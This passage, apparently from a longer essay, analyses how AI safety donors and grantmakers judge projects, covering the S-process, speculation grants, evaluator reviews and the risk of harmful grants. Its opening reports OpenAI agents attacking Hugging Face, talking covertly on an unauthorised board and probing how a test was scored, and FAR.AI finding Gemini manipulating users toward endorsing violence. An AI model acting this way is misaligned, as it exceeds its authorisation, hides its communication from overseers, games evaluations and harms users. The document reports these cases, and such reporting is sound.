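METR and Redwood Research both investigated the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. METR reported that the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised, and that they seemed to be trying more to learn how the test was scored than to steal the answers.

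Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the company's technical report. On 18 August, Axios reported on OpenAI's two-week training pause. OpenAI, METR and Redwood did not publish their reports until 26 August, according to Fortune. So the public would have known about the attack without these reports, and their publication can't have caused the first pause, although OpenAI may have heard some of the findings earlier.

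Without the outside investigators, people would have had to rely much more on OpenAI's account of its own failure. Few other groups had both the skill to do the work and enough independence for the public to believe them. How much their work reduced the risk depends on what others did with the findings. Senator Hawley opened his inquiry in September, after the reports appeared, but the disclosures in July might have been enough by themselves to prompt it.

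The investigations also show why early evaluations can mislead. Donors had supported Redwood for years before this incident gave it an obvious public use. An evaluator in 2025 who counted only what Redwood had already achieved would have missed the value of having such a team ready.

In the other case, FAR.AI, a research charity, tested whether AI models would try to persuade people of harmful things. Founders Pledge reports that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, even though it refused the same request when someone made it directly. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

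If the account is accurate, it is about as clear as evidence gets in this field, because FAR.AI found a specific fault, told Google, and the fault shrank. But Founders Pledge gives the account to explain its $500,000 grant to FAR.AI's team, so it has a reason to present the work favourably. The grant pays for later tests for the European Union's AI Office, so Google's change is evidence that the team is good, not a result of the grant.

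Google might also have found the problem itself. Founders Pledge notes that Google was the only major AI company whose published safety framework tracked manipulation as a formal capability. Google was therefore probably more receptive than its rivals would have been, and perhaps closer to testing for the problem anyway. But even with that framework, Google released a model with the fault.

The 50-point fall in compliance was measured on topics where FAR.AI had already caught Gemini misbehaving. Google could have achieved it by teaching the model to refuse those topics and little else. FAR.AI could check this by testing topics that Google has never seen. It could also test models from companies that received no warning. If compliance fell by 50 points for Gemini and by 20 points for the other companies' models over the same period, the disclosure probably accounts for about 30 of the 50 points.

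Even a lasting improvement would be several steps away from preventing a catastrophe. A chatbot that won't argue for mass violence is clearly better than one that will, but a donor worried about catastrophe would value the work mostly because the experience of fixing the chatbot might help Google control a much more powerful system. How likely that is remains a matter of judgement.

### Cost-effectiveness models and looking back

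Some organisations try to quantify such judgements. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published cost-effectiveness models of programmes meant to bring people into AI safety research. It expressed the benefits in quality-adjusted research years, which are years of research weighted by the researcher's ability and the topic's relevance.

An organisation can look up some inputs to a model of this kind, such as what an event cost and how many people came, but it has to guess most of the others. Nobody records how many participants would have worked on safety anyway, how long the rest will stay in the field, or how many times more valuable one research topic is than another.

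Guesses about a workshop's effects can change its estimated cost per year of research tenfold. Suppose a workshop costs $100,000 and 200 people attend. If 2% of them move into safety research because of it, stay for five years, and work on topics half as relevant as the best ones, the workshop produces 4 × 5 × 0.5 = 10 years of research, adjusted for relevance, at $10,000 each. If only 0.5% move and their topics are a fifth as relevant as the best ones, it produces one adjusted year for $100,000. Both sets of guesses are reasonable, and the workshop's records fit them equally well.

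A model that counts only safety research can't show that a workshop did more harm than good. If two participants later improve AI capabilities at a large company, the model leaves them out. To find out whether the workshop might do harm, a donor has to add a term for these participants, with another guess about how much damage each one does. The model is still useful because it shows which guess matters most. Here, a follow-up survey of attendees and of people who applied too late for a place would help more than a more elaborate formula.

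Evaluating old grants replaces some guesses with facts, but the verdict can depend on when the evaluation is done. In December 2019 MIRI believed its 2017 programme was making "steady progress", although it was disappointed with the concrete results so far. A year later it gave the programme up. An evaluator who relied on MIRI's own reports in 2019 would probably have rated the grants as promising.

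Funders could make these reviews more reliable by writing down, before each grant, what they expect to see and by when. Someone with no stake in the result could then check a random sample of the grants. If the funder chooses the sample, readers will mostly hear about the successes. The assessment will also depend on the charity's candour if the charity supplies the evidence.

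## How evaluators and grantmakers choose without outcome data

Grantmakers have to choose projects years before anyone can check their judgement against results, so they assess people, plans and arguments. Their methods differ mainly in how many people assess each project, who can overrule them, and whether anyone later reviews the decision.

### One investigator and one signature

At Coefficient Giving, one grantmaker does most of the work on a grant. A proposal may arrive through an open call, or the grantmaker may think of a project and look for someone to run it. The grantmaker investigates the plan and the people behind it, then writes a recommendation for a colleague to approve.

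The grantmaker can also change the project. An applicant may have to expand one part and drop another, or reach a milestone before receiving the second half of the money.

This method can uncover facts that an application form would not. Someone who has followed a charity for years may know that its best researcher is about to leave, or that another funder has already promised the money. The method is much worse at catching the grantmaker's own mistakes, because the colleague who approves the grant is responding to the case the grantmaker has made.

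Coefficient Giving has some protection against shared mistakes because one of its teams plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while the others choose grants that make sense for a wider range of arrival dates. It has also named the staff behind some of its largest recent grants, such as Jake Mendel and Matt MacDermott for Redwood. If it did this for every grant, outsiders could compare grantmakers' records once each record was long enough to be informative.

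### Hits-based giving and its excuse for failure

Coefficient's tolerance of failure goes back to an essay on hits-based giving that Karnofsky published in 2016, when the organisation was called Open Philanthropy. He argued that a few enormous successes may account for most of what philanthropy achieves, much as a few companies account for most of a venture capital fund's profits. One of his examples was the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution. In his view, a funder seeking such successes shouldn't insist on strong evidence or expect to justify every decision fully in writing, since those rules would exclude many of the best opportunities.

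Critics object that this doctrine lets a funder take credit for any grant that succeeds and excuse any that fails by saying it always expected most grants to fail.

The doctrine can be tested against the whole portfolio, however. If one grant in 50 should be a great success, the chance of making 200 grants without one is under 2%, so such a record would be strong evidence of bad choices. But the funder has to define a great success in advance, because otherwise it can pick its most respectable project afterwards and count that as one.

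The comparison with venture capital also fails when a project can do harm. An investor who backs a bad company can lose only the investment, but a bad grant can do harm that far exceeds the amount granted. Suppose a fund makes 50 grants of $1 million each, and one produces benefits worth $100 million. If the other 49 achieve nothing, the fund is $50 million ahead. If one of those 49 instead does $100 million of harm, the fund is $50 million behind. A funder can safely ignore its failures only if very harmful grants are much rarer than very good ones.

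### How the S-process turns opinions into grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses several judges and doesn't require them to agree. The "S" in its S-process stands for "simulation", because the software shows how the grants would change if the funders trusted different people. *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations* credits the design to Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka.

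The funders first choose recommenders to read the applications. For each applicant, a recommender draws a marginal value curve, which shows how much good the next dollar would do after the applicant has received a given amount. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their curves, and the funders decide how much money to put behind each recommender. An algorithm then allocates the money by taking the recommenders in turn (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). On each turn, a recommender's money goes to the applicant where that recommender thinks the next dollar would do the most good. The funders can still reject the result.

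Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, each have $300,000 to distribute among three charities. The table shows the value they put on each successive $100,000.

| Charity | Ana: first, second, third $100,000 | Ben: first, second, third $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability group | 10, 8, 6 | 3, 1, 0 |
| Policy group | 7, 5, 3 | 9, 6, 4 |
| Training programme | 2, 1, 0 | 8, 5, 2 |

Ana goes first and gives the interpretability group $100,000, a grant she values at 10. Ben gives $100,000 to the policy group. Ana values the policy group's first $100,000 at 7, but Ben has already given it. She values the second at only 5, so she gives another $100,000 to the interpretability group. Ben then funds the training programme. On the last two turns, Ana gives the interpretability group its third $100,000 and Ben gives the policy group its second.

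The interpretability group ends up with $300,000, the policy group with $200,000 and the training programme with $100,000. If Ana had been the only recommender, with the same $300,000, she would have given the policy group $100,000. Ben's grant displaced hers, so the software moved that money to what she considered the next-best use.

A committee that added the two sets of values would have given $300,000 to the policy group and $200,000 to the interpretability group. The S-process favours a charity with one enthusiastic supporter over one that everyone quite likes. This helps original projects, which often divide opinion. But Ben's low opinion of the interpretability group has no effect on its grant. Even if he thought its research would help someone build a dangerous system, the group would still get $300,000 unless he persuaded Ana or the funders.

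### Where the curves go wrong

The algorithm works well only if the curves match what recommenders believe. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a recommender from the 2026 round describes an experienced colleague whose curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. The colleague changed some of the curves after the author objected. A recommender who thought they might be that colleague replied that the figures made more sense in context but endorsed the rest of the criticism.

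A funder's assumptions about the value of money can also lead to larger grants for applicants who ask for more. In 2021, SFF's software assumed by default that the value of each additional dollar to a charity fell in a straight line, reaching zero at the most the charity could use. Suppose a charity's first dollar is worth 10, and the round runs out of money when the next dollar anywhere is worth 4. If a recommender believes the charity could use at most $200,000, the value falls to 4 at $120,000, so the charity gets $120,000. If the charity convinces the recommender that it could find some use for $400,000, the grant doubles to $240,000, even if its plans for the first $200,000 haven't changed.

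Recommenders also have little time. For 2026, SFF told them to expect 30 hours of work, in which they had to skim about 200 proposals and form opinions on at least 50. That allows at most 36 minutes for each of the 50, before subtracting time for meetings. The critic thinks they read no application in full, and says recommenders often relied on AI summaries. They also complain that recommenders pay too little attention to whether Good Ventures would otherwise pay, which determines how much of a grant is displacement.

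SFF disputed some details, replying that recommenders did divide the proposals among themselves and that it does interview users of its software. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender four times, considers the specific criticisms valid. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), he says he has sometimes spent several times the suggested 30 hours and still felt short of time, but he remains positive about the process overall. Even the critical recommender guessed that SFF's grants achieve more than half of what a better system could achieve with the same money.

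*Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, by the same recommender, points out that a foundation, unlike a temporary panel, can make someone responsible for following a charity from year to year and can offer money on condition that the charity changes its plans. A commenter adds that someone hired as a recommender for three months can't promise to fund a missing project and then look for a founder. SFF answers that its panels have more continuity than this suggests, because three to six of the six to twelve recommenders usually return.

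The post's author also doubts Habryka's claim that the S-process helps funders avoid confidence tricks. Recommenders compete for the funder's approval, so they probably have even more reason than a foundation's staff to say what the funder wants to hear. Habryka answers that a foundation's staff share a reputation and tend to present a united front to their funder, while S-process recommenders with different worldviews criticise one another's choices. Competition should expose mistakes that a rival recommender can recognise, but it won't expose assumptions that the funder and all the recommenders share.

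### Fast grants with a later check

An SFF applicant who can't wait for the annual round can ask for a speculation grant. About 40 "speculators" have individual budgets, typically $400,000, and each can approve a grant alone. An applicant also normally needs one of these grants to be sure of consideration in the main round.

The next panel of recommenders judges the speculators. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* explains this with an invented speculator, Alice, who has a budget of $200,000 and gives $50,000 of it to the Beta Institute. If the next round recommends $80,000 for the institute, the institute receives only the remaining $30,000. If the round recommends less than $50,000, the institute keeps the $50,000.

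Alice's budget changes depending on how the recommenders judge her grant. The software compares the grant with the most valuable dollar in the round. If it rates her $50,000 as equivalent to $33,000 of those best dollars, and Tallinn has set aside three times the total value of all the speculation grants, measured the same way, her budget grows by 3 × $33,000 = $99,000. She then has $150,000 + $99,000 = $249,000, which she can use only for future grants.

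SFF calls the promised adjustment an "impact future", but bases it on opinions formed a few months after the grant, when most research projects have hardly begun. The system can detect a speculator who funds projects that better-informed colleagues consider weak, but not a project that everyone admires and that later fails. A speculator who is right about an unpopular project will also lose budget, at least until the recommenders change their minds.

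### Lightcone Commons and the choice of evaluators

*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a new programme that extends the S-process to many funders at once. Each evaluator ranks projects in a "funding order", which sets out where the money should go first and when it should move to the next project. Funders can write their own orders. They can also rank the evaluators, for example by following one until their next recommendation seems no better than another's.

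When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one funder has $6 million and would give the project up to $100,000, while another has $2 million and would give up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, so the larger funder pays $75,000 and the smaller one $25,000. The smaller funder then pays the last $50,000 alone, for a total of $75,000 each. This removes much of the incentive to wait for the other to pay, although a funder could still understate how much it likes a project.

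Habryka suggests that funders spend about 10 hours on the evaluators' notes and debates before choosing whom to follow, or about 50 hours if they want to choose projects directly. He expects participants will probably give at least $50,000, so the platform isn't directly useful to someone with $1,000.

Evaluators don't have to look at every application and can stick to subjects they know. Mowshowitz, who joined the first round as an evaluator, welcomed this after struggling to keep track of more than 200 applications at SFF. Specialisation should improve their judgements, but a project outside everyone's speciality may get no attention.

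Payment could distort the judgements too. Evaluators receive 2% of the money that follows their recommendations, and the platform charges a separate 3% fee. An evaluator who directs $5 million would normally earn $100,000 whether or not the projects succeed. Because evaluators earn more when funders trust them, they have some incentive to do careful work, but also to write confidently and to avoid advising funders to hold on to their money. Habryka personally selects the evaluators, except those funders bring with them.

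### Evaluating the evaluators

Giving What We Can serves donors who lack the time or money to take part in such a process. It evaluates the evaluators and grantmakers rather than the charities they choose. A donor who follows its advice therefore relies on both its judgment of a fund and the fund's judgment of a charity.

For *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, Giving What We Can asked each organisation for information, identified the questions most likely to change its own decision, and investigated those until it could justify a conclusion. This took about 10 researcher-days per organisation, including planning and internal discussion.

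They decided to rely on the Long-Term Future Fund because it attracted good applicants, had a sound basic procedure for choosing among them, and could use much more money. They also found that its managers kept thin records of their reasoning and took too long to answer applicants.

The other fund they recommended was Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, which supported larger projects that donors could more easily understand. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, praised Longview's wide network and the clear reasoning in the grant documents he saw. But he saw only one grant that Longview had investigated thoroughly and then rejected. He also hadn't checked detailed examples of how Longview coordinated with other funders, which was an important gap because many of the projects it supported would probably have found money elsewhere.

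Giving What We Can had a conflict of interest in evaluating this fund. It had started the fund in 2022 and written its publicity, and the two organisations that ran the evaluation and the publicity were a single organisation until partway through the review. It disclosed the conflict and gave up the publicity work.

Giving What We Can had first planned to ask whether an evaluator reliably found the most cost-effective opportunities, but outside reviewers objected that nobody could meet that test. It instead asked the easier question of whether it could find a clearly better alternative to the evaluator. It also couldn't justify preferring one of the two funds to the other, so its own Risks and Resilience Fund gave half its money to each.

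An evaluation like this can expose careless reasoning. In the same year, Giving What We Can declined to rely on Animal Charity Evaluators' recommendations because the process behind them didn't pay enough attention to the effect of an additional dollar. But such an evaluation can't establish whether a careful fund reduces the risk from AI. Townsend notes that experts on catastrophic risks often disagree about whether a grant does good or harm, so two funds could follow the same sound procedure and reach opposite decisions.

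### What donors have left after the closures

Those recommendations lasted almost three years. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* listed both funds among those to re-examine next, but both announced in 2026 that they were closing.

In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, a departing manager explains that many other funders now make the kinds of grants the fund pioneered, and that its managers had more valuable things to do. Some of the grants the managers liked best also created legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. They didn't pass the name to their successors because they thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. About $2.8 million of the remaining money would go to existing applicants and similar projects, partly through Lightcone Commons, and $0.9 million would go to the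 new Transformative AI Fund.

Giving What We Can then approached eight evaluators as possible replacements, but only one, Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, was available and ready for assessment, according to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. Giving What We Can hoped to have the results of that assessment by December 2026. A favourable result would not help donors decide where to give for AI safety.

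Donations that reached the Risks and Resilience Fund before October 2026 will go to the final grant rounds of the two closing funds. Some later donations may go to the nuclear fund. The rest will be held until a new set of evaluations in early 2027. Giving What We Can expects to resume quarterly grants in the second quarter of that year. If it finds no evaluator worth relying on, its researchers expect to choose projects themselves after consulting experts.

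A donor who wants to support AI safety sooner can give to the Transformative AI Fund or Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. Giving What We Can lists both but doesn't recommend them, because it hasn't evaluated either. Waiting for its verdict is reasonable for someone who mainly worries about funding a bad grantmaker. Waiting makes less sense for someone who thinks the next few months are unusually important, since the evaluators will still have no outcome data in the spring.

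### Individuals who publish their reasoning

Some individuals have independently published comparisons of charities. From 2016 to 2021, a pseudonymous writer called Larks published a long review of AI safety research each December. Larks read and summarised what each organisation had produced that year and compared it with the organisation's budget and reserves.

This gave small donors an unusually detailed view of the research, including papers that few of them would otherwise have read. It worked badly for groups such as MIRI that kept most of their work private, and it mostly measured average output over the past year rather than what additional donations would produce. Larks encoded the final decision about where to donate in a simple cipher so that readers could form their own opinion first.

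Mowshowitz published guides to charities in 2024 and 2025, and plans another for 2026. The guides draw on what he learned about applicants as an SFF recommender. He indicates how much money each organisation needs and how confident he is in it, and he warns readers not to simply defer to him. The guides cover far more charities than one person could investigate thoroughly, and he is less likely to know about charities that never applied to SFF.

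In 2024, the donor Michael Dickens compared organisations working on AI policy and explained why he preferred policy to technical research. He built a rough model in which a donation to research matters only if it turns just too little research to solve alignment into just enough. His central guesses were that a solution would cost $100 billion and that people would spend $1 billion, but he was very uncertain about both numbers, so there was still some chance that they would be close.

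In Dickens's model, policy work was about three times as cost-effective as research. With somewhat more pessimistic assumptions, it was more than a thousand times as cost-effective. The advantage disappeared if the chance of solving alignment without government intervention was already close to 50%. Dickens admitted that he had no expertise in AI and had decided to support policy work before building the model.

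One of his inputs already looks too low. He expected people to spend $1 billion in total, but Coefficient alone expects to commit more than that in 2026 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Because he published the number, readers can replace it and see whether the conclusion changes, which they can rarely do with a large foundation's decisions.

### Paying for results afterwards

A prize lets a funder wait until the work exists before paying for it. In 2017 and 2018, Christiano funded a series of prizes for recently published AI alignment research, with Mowshowitz among the judges. SFF's prize for starting inspections between AI companies applies the same idea to a political result. Judges can tell whether an inspection has taken place much more easily than they can predict which applicant will arrange one.

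Prizes shift the risk from the funder to the researcher. If a project costs $100,000 and has a 10% chance of winning, the prize must be worth at least $1 million for the researcher to break even on average. Few people can afford to lose $100,000 nine times out of ten. An investor could pay the costs in return for a share of the prize, but the investor would then face the grantmaker's original problem of choosing projects in advance.

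SFF's speculation grants avoid this by paying researchers at the start and rewarding the grantmaker later. *Launching Lightspeed Grants* announced a similar system for an earlier programme, in which organisers would raise or cut the budget of a grantmaker who made quick grants after judging the value of those grants. In both cases, someone still has to decide what the work was worth. A judge can see after one year whether a tool works, but it may take ten years to see whether it made AI safer, and a prize that late offers little encouragement.

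Prizes also encourage gambling when the worst possible reward is zero. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 90% chance of doing 20 units of harm. Its expected effect is 10 − 18 = −8, so nobody should start it. But if a prize pays in proportion to the good and deducts nothing for the harm, the expected reward is equivalent to 10 units. A speculator's budget creates the same incentive, because a harmful grant costs no more than a useless one. To remove the incentive, judges would have to value a successful project by the effect that could reasonably have been expected at the start, including the potential harm it avoided.

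### Whether the judges are independent

All these methods are less convincing because the same people use several of them. Habryka helped design the S-process, has been an SFF recommender and speculator, managed grants at the Long-Term Future Fund and now runs Lightcone Commons. Mowshowitz recommends grants at SFF, makes speculation grants, evaluates projects for Lightcone Commons and writes public guides. A charity that impresses both of them can receive what look like half a dozen separate endorsements.

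Five of the nine recommenders named in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* also appear on its public list of speculators from that year. The software excludes a speculator's own valuations when scoring that speculator's grants, but speculators can still judge one another's grants. Two of the six recommenders on the 2025 main track, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were leaders of MIRI. SFF's practice has been to stop recommenders from funding organisations with which they have a conflict of interest, but other panel members can still fund those organisations.

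The same question came up when the Long-Term Future Fund closed. Lightcone waived its fees on the fund's money to avoid the appearance of a conflict, since Habryka worked for both. A commenter approved but said the fees were a smaller problem than personal ties, because many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The commenter thought this was inevitable in such a small field, and acceptable if everyone acknowledged it.

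In his 2016 essay, Karnofsky defended friendships between grantmakers and the people they consult or fund. Open Philanthropy looked for staff with deep experience and strong connections in a field, so they were often friends with the best advisers and grant candidates. A rule against funding friends would have excluded many of the people who knew most. Friends also know things that strangers miss, such as whether a researcher finishes projects or treats staff badly.

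This is a good reason to consult insiders, but not to consult only insiders. If *k* judges are equally accurate and the correlation between any two judges' errors is *ρ*, their average is as accurate as that of *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. If six insiders' errors had a correlation of 0.5, their average would be only as accurate as that of about 1.7 independent judges, and adding more insiders with the same correlation could never raise that number above 2.

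An outsider can therefore help even if they know much less. Suppose an outsider's typical error is twice as large as an insider's but unrelated to the insiders' errors. Giving the outsider's opinion about an eighth of the weight would reduce the variance of the combined error by 13%, while adding a seventh insider would reduce it by 2%. The correlation of 0.5 between insiders' errors is invented, since no funder has published the data needed to measure it. SFF and Lightcone Commons already record evaluators' separate judgements, so they could estimate how often their evaluators agree. To learn whether their evaluators make the same mistakes, they would also have to find out which past grants failed.

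## Deciding when a grant might do harm

Some of the people who know AI safety philanthropy best don't claim to be sure that a given grant does good. In July 2025, Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours asked Holden Karnofsky whether someone working on a well-defined AI safety project could be 60% confident of helping, or only 51%. According to 80,000 Hours' transcript, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he replied, "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49." Karnofsky thinks people overestimate how reliably good their actions are, and accepts that his own work may turn out to have done harm.

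Before the Long-Term Future Fund closed, one of its managers made a similar admission to a sceptical forum user. Speaking personally, the manager said nobody could show that donating to the fund was definitely beneficial, because that wasn't true. The manager doubted that any attempt to improve the long-term future could have much more than a 60% or 70% chance of success, but warned that these figures were rough.

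Both were answering a harder question than whether a grant lowers the risk from AI. Karnofsky counted effects on everyone who will live over the next several billion years, and said even bednets would be close to 50/50 by that standard. Wiblin suggested that over 20 to 50 years the odds for alignment or security research are nearer 60/40, and that by far the most likely result is no effect at all. Karnofsky broadly agreed that a narrower aim makes 60/40 more reasonable.

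Suppose 95% of projects change nothing, and of the rest, 60% help and 40% do harm. Then 3% of all projects help and 2% do harm. A donor to any one project is far more likely to waste the money than to do harm.

### What a small edge is worth

A large grant can be worth making even if it is only slightly more likely to help than to do harm. Suppose a grant has a 51% chance of cutting the probability of an AI catastrophe by 100 in a billion and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is 51 − 49 = 2 in a billion. If the donor's only alternative is a safe project that would certainly cut the probability by 1 in a billion, the risky grant has twice the expected benefit, despite its 49% chance of doing harm.

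If a grant is 51% likely to help and 49% likely to do harm, the expected gain disappears once the possible harm is just over 4% larger than the possible benefit. At 60/40, the harm would have to be 50% larger. Nobody can estimate the effects of AI safety research to within 4%, so a donor who believes the odds are 51/49 has little reason to be confident that the expected effect is positive.

Bias is a bigger problem than imprecision. If a donor's estimates are too high as often as they are too low, the mistakes roughly cancel over many grants. Karnofsky thinks donors mostly err on the side of optimism. A donor who thinks a grant is 55% likely to help and 45% likely to harm, and who is typically ten points too optimistic, should expect to do harm.

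Spreading money over many grants makes it more likely that they do more good than harm overall. If each grant independently has a 51% chance of doing one unit of good and a 49% chance of doing one unit of harm, the chance of a positive total is 58% for 101 grants, 74% for 1,001 and 98% for 10,001. Karnofsky used this reasoning to explain why doubling all AI safety work would probably have better than 51/49 odds of doing good, even though each project is so uncertain.

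The fund manager gave the same argument and then listed its weaknesses. One terrible grant can outweigh all the good ones, a funder may not make enough grants that matter, and grants chosen on the same view of the world can fail together. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the grants' results would keep the chance of a positive total at about 53%, however many grants the funder made. This matters to a donor who relies on diversification to avoid doing harm, but not to one who cares only about the expected effect, which correlation doesn't change.

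### Whether the worst grants are as extreme as the best

Hits-based giving depends on the best charitable projects doing orders of magnitude more good than average ones. Kokotajlo and Oprea accept that they do, but argue that the usual reasons for believing this also suggest that the worst projects do orders of magnitude more harm than ordinary harmful ones.

Charity is an inefficient market. Donors don't compete to find the best projects the way investors compete for profits, so some excellent projects stay unfunded. Harmful projects can also survive, because the people who pay for a charity's work are usually not the people it affects.

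Another reason is that a campaign's effect might be the number of people it reaches, multiplied by the change in each person's behaviour and the number of years the change lasts. If each of these can vary tenfold, the effect can vary a thousandfold. The harm can vary just as widely if the campaign changes people's behaviour for the worse.

This argument is about how large a harm could be, not how often harm happens. Funders try to choose good projects, and most mistakes leave a project with no effect, such as a campaign that reaches nobody. People also tend to stop a project once they see that it is harmful, while a successful project attracts more money. Extreme harm could therefore be much rarer than extreme success.

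These protections fail when the harm is hard to see or impossible to reverse. In AI safety, the obvious candidates are the AI companies founded with help from people who were worried about AI. The fund manager thought it implausible that helping to found them had done only a little harm, but was unsure whether people with similar views had done more good or harm overall. A handful of disputed cases can't show how common such disasters are.

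If even a few grants do great harm, a funder's good record is less reassuring. Suppose that out of 1,000 grants, 999 do one unit of good each and the other does 1,000 units of harm. Overall, the grants leave the world slightly worse off. Yet a funder who made 100 of them has a 90% chance of having a record with no harmful grants.

Kokotajlo and Oprea conclude that donors should judge a type of project by its worst examples as well as its best. They reject the philosopher William MacAskill's suggestion that the value of a class's best member is a good approximation of the value of the whole class. In the example above, a check that halved the chance of disaster would be worth half a unit per grant, so a funder should be willing to give up almost half of each ordinary grant's value for it. Such checks make more sense for a new law or company than for an interpretability paper, because few papers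 have enough influence to do 1,000 times the harm of a typical project.

They also point out that preventing a disastrous project can do as much good as funding an excellent one. A disastrous project is difficult to prevent when any one of a dozen funders can pay for it.

### When one approval is enough

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, reportedly thinking that a few "could do little harm". Many other people could have imported rabbits but had not. Austin's rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

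Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use this example to illustrate the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any one of several people can start a project alone, the most optimistic person decides whether it happens. A harmful project is therefore too likely to go ahead, even if everyone wants to do good and nobody tends to be too optimistic.

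Suppose a grant's true value is −1, and each funder's estimate of that value has an independent, normally distributed error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A funder approves the grant if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error of more than +1 and happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of *n* funders approves is 1 − 0.84ⁿ, or 58% with five funders and 89% with thirteen.

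The same thing happens at auctions, where the highest bidder has often paid too much. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) notes that every other bidder thinks the winner paid too much.

Giving every funder a veto would stop almost all harmful grants, but it would also stop many good ones. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, since the most pessimistic funder now decides. The table compares three rules for five funders whose errors are independent.

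| Rule | Harmful grant (value −1) goes ahead | Good grant (value +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one funder can approve it | 58% | Over 99% |
| A majority must approve it | 3% | 97% |
| Any one funder can veto it | 0.01% | 42% |

A majority vote works well here, but donors rarely hold one. They can get some of the same benefit without consulting anyone if each sets a stricter standard for approving grants. If the value of possible grants averages zero with a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two funders should approve a grant only if it seems worth more than 0.54, and each of four only if it seems worth more than 1. With four funders, the stricter standard reduces the chance that somebody funds the harmful grant from 50% to 9%, and somebody still funds the good one 94% of the time.

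These figures change if funders tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two funders' errors is 0.5, the chance that at least one of five approves the harmful grant falls from 58% to 41%, because there are fewer independent chances to get it wrong. But the chance that a majority approves it rises from 3% to 11%. The curse is therefore weaker in a close-knit group of funders, but requiring a majority vote also protects less against harmful grants.

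The strongest reason to doubt the remedy is that, as *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* concedes, many advances came from people whose contemporaries would have outvoted them. One of the paper's examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most others with access would presumably have objected. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to defend acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse was a useful corrective.

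A donor who refuses to fund anything that others dislike will avoid dangerous projects but also miss unusual research. In 2005, most foundations might have voted against funding AI safety work. It seems sensible to reserve extra caution for grants that critics fear will do serious and irreversible harm, rather than apply it to every grant they consider a poor investment.

The reason for a rejection therefore matters. Coefficient Giving is short of staff time, so a refusal from it is little evidence of harm by itself. But if three funders have separately declined a project because they thought it would help a company build dangerous AI sooner, a fourth should hesitate even if its own estimate is positive. Applicants have little reason to volunteer this information, but a donor can ask them which other funders have considered the project, then ask those funders why they declined.

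### A panel for disputed grants

One funder's organisers have tried to collect such objections systematically. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) helps to make the grants recommended through SFF. It can refuse to handle a grant if it thinks the possible harm outweighs the benefit, according to its *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026). In 2026 SFC asked a panel of outside organisations to review 30 to 35 proposed grants. Members could give a positive or negative opinion on each grant or abstain, and could add comments.

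All nine members come from organisations that Survival and Flourishing Corp had worked with or recommended for funding. Four of these organisations agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation.

The panel only gives advice, and Survival and Flourishing Corp makes the decision. It usually tells SFF's recommenders and speculators how many opinions were positive and how many were negative, but only its staff and the funders see who gave which opinion.

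Early messages to recommenders and speculators described the panel differently, as a body that voted on grants and could approve or veto them. Survival and Flourishing Corp attributes the discrepancy to internal confusion, for which its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, takes responsibility.

If each of the nine members had been able to block a grant alone, a good grant with a value of +1 would have had only a 21% chance of being approved, compared with 99% under a majority vote, assuming the same independent errors as before. With an advisory panel, the organisers follow neither rule and can give more weight to a specific, well-informed objection than to general dislike.

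The panel's members work in the fields they judge, so they may know that a campaign would antagonise an important official or that a proposed experiment would be useful to AI developers. They can also speak frankly, because applicants won't learn what the members wrote. But this secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to notice if a member has criticised an applicant who competes with them for funding. Since Survival and Flourishing Corp picked the members from its own circle, they may also share its blind spots.

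The funder has not said how many grants it declined after hearing from the panel, so outsiders can't judge how much the advice affected its decisions. Publishing that number, and later checking what happened to the disputed projects that found funding elsewhere, would show whether the panel can identify harmful projects or only controversial ones.

### When people disagree about what counts as harm

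Two people can agree on a grant's effects and disagree about whether they are harmful. For example, a law that allowed only a few companies to train the most powerful AI would make those companies easier to supervise but give the people who control them more power. A donor who mainly fears that AI will escape human control may want the law, while one who mainly fears dictatorship may consider it a disaster. Karnofsky thinks that almost anything affecting AI policy pushes the world toward one side of this trade-off or the other, and that even technical alignment research can do so by changing what politicians think is possible.

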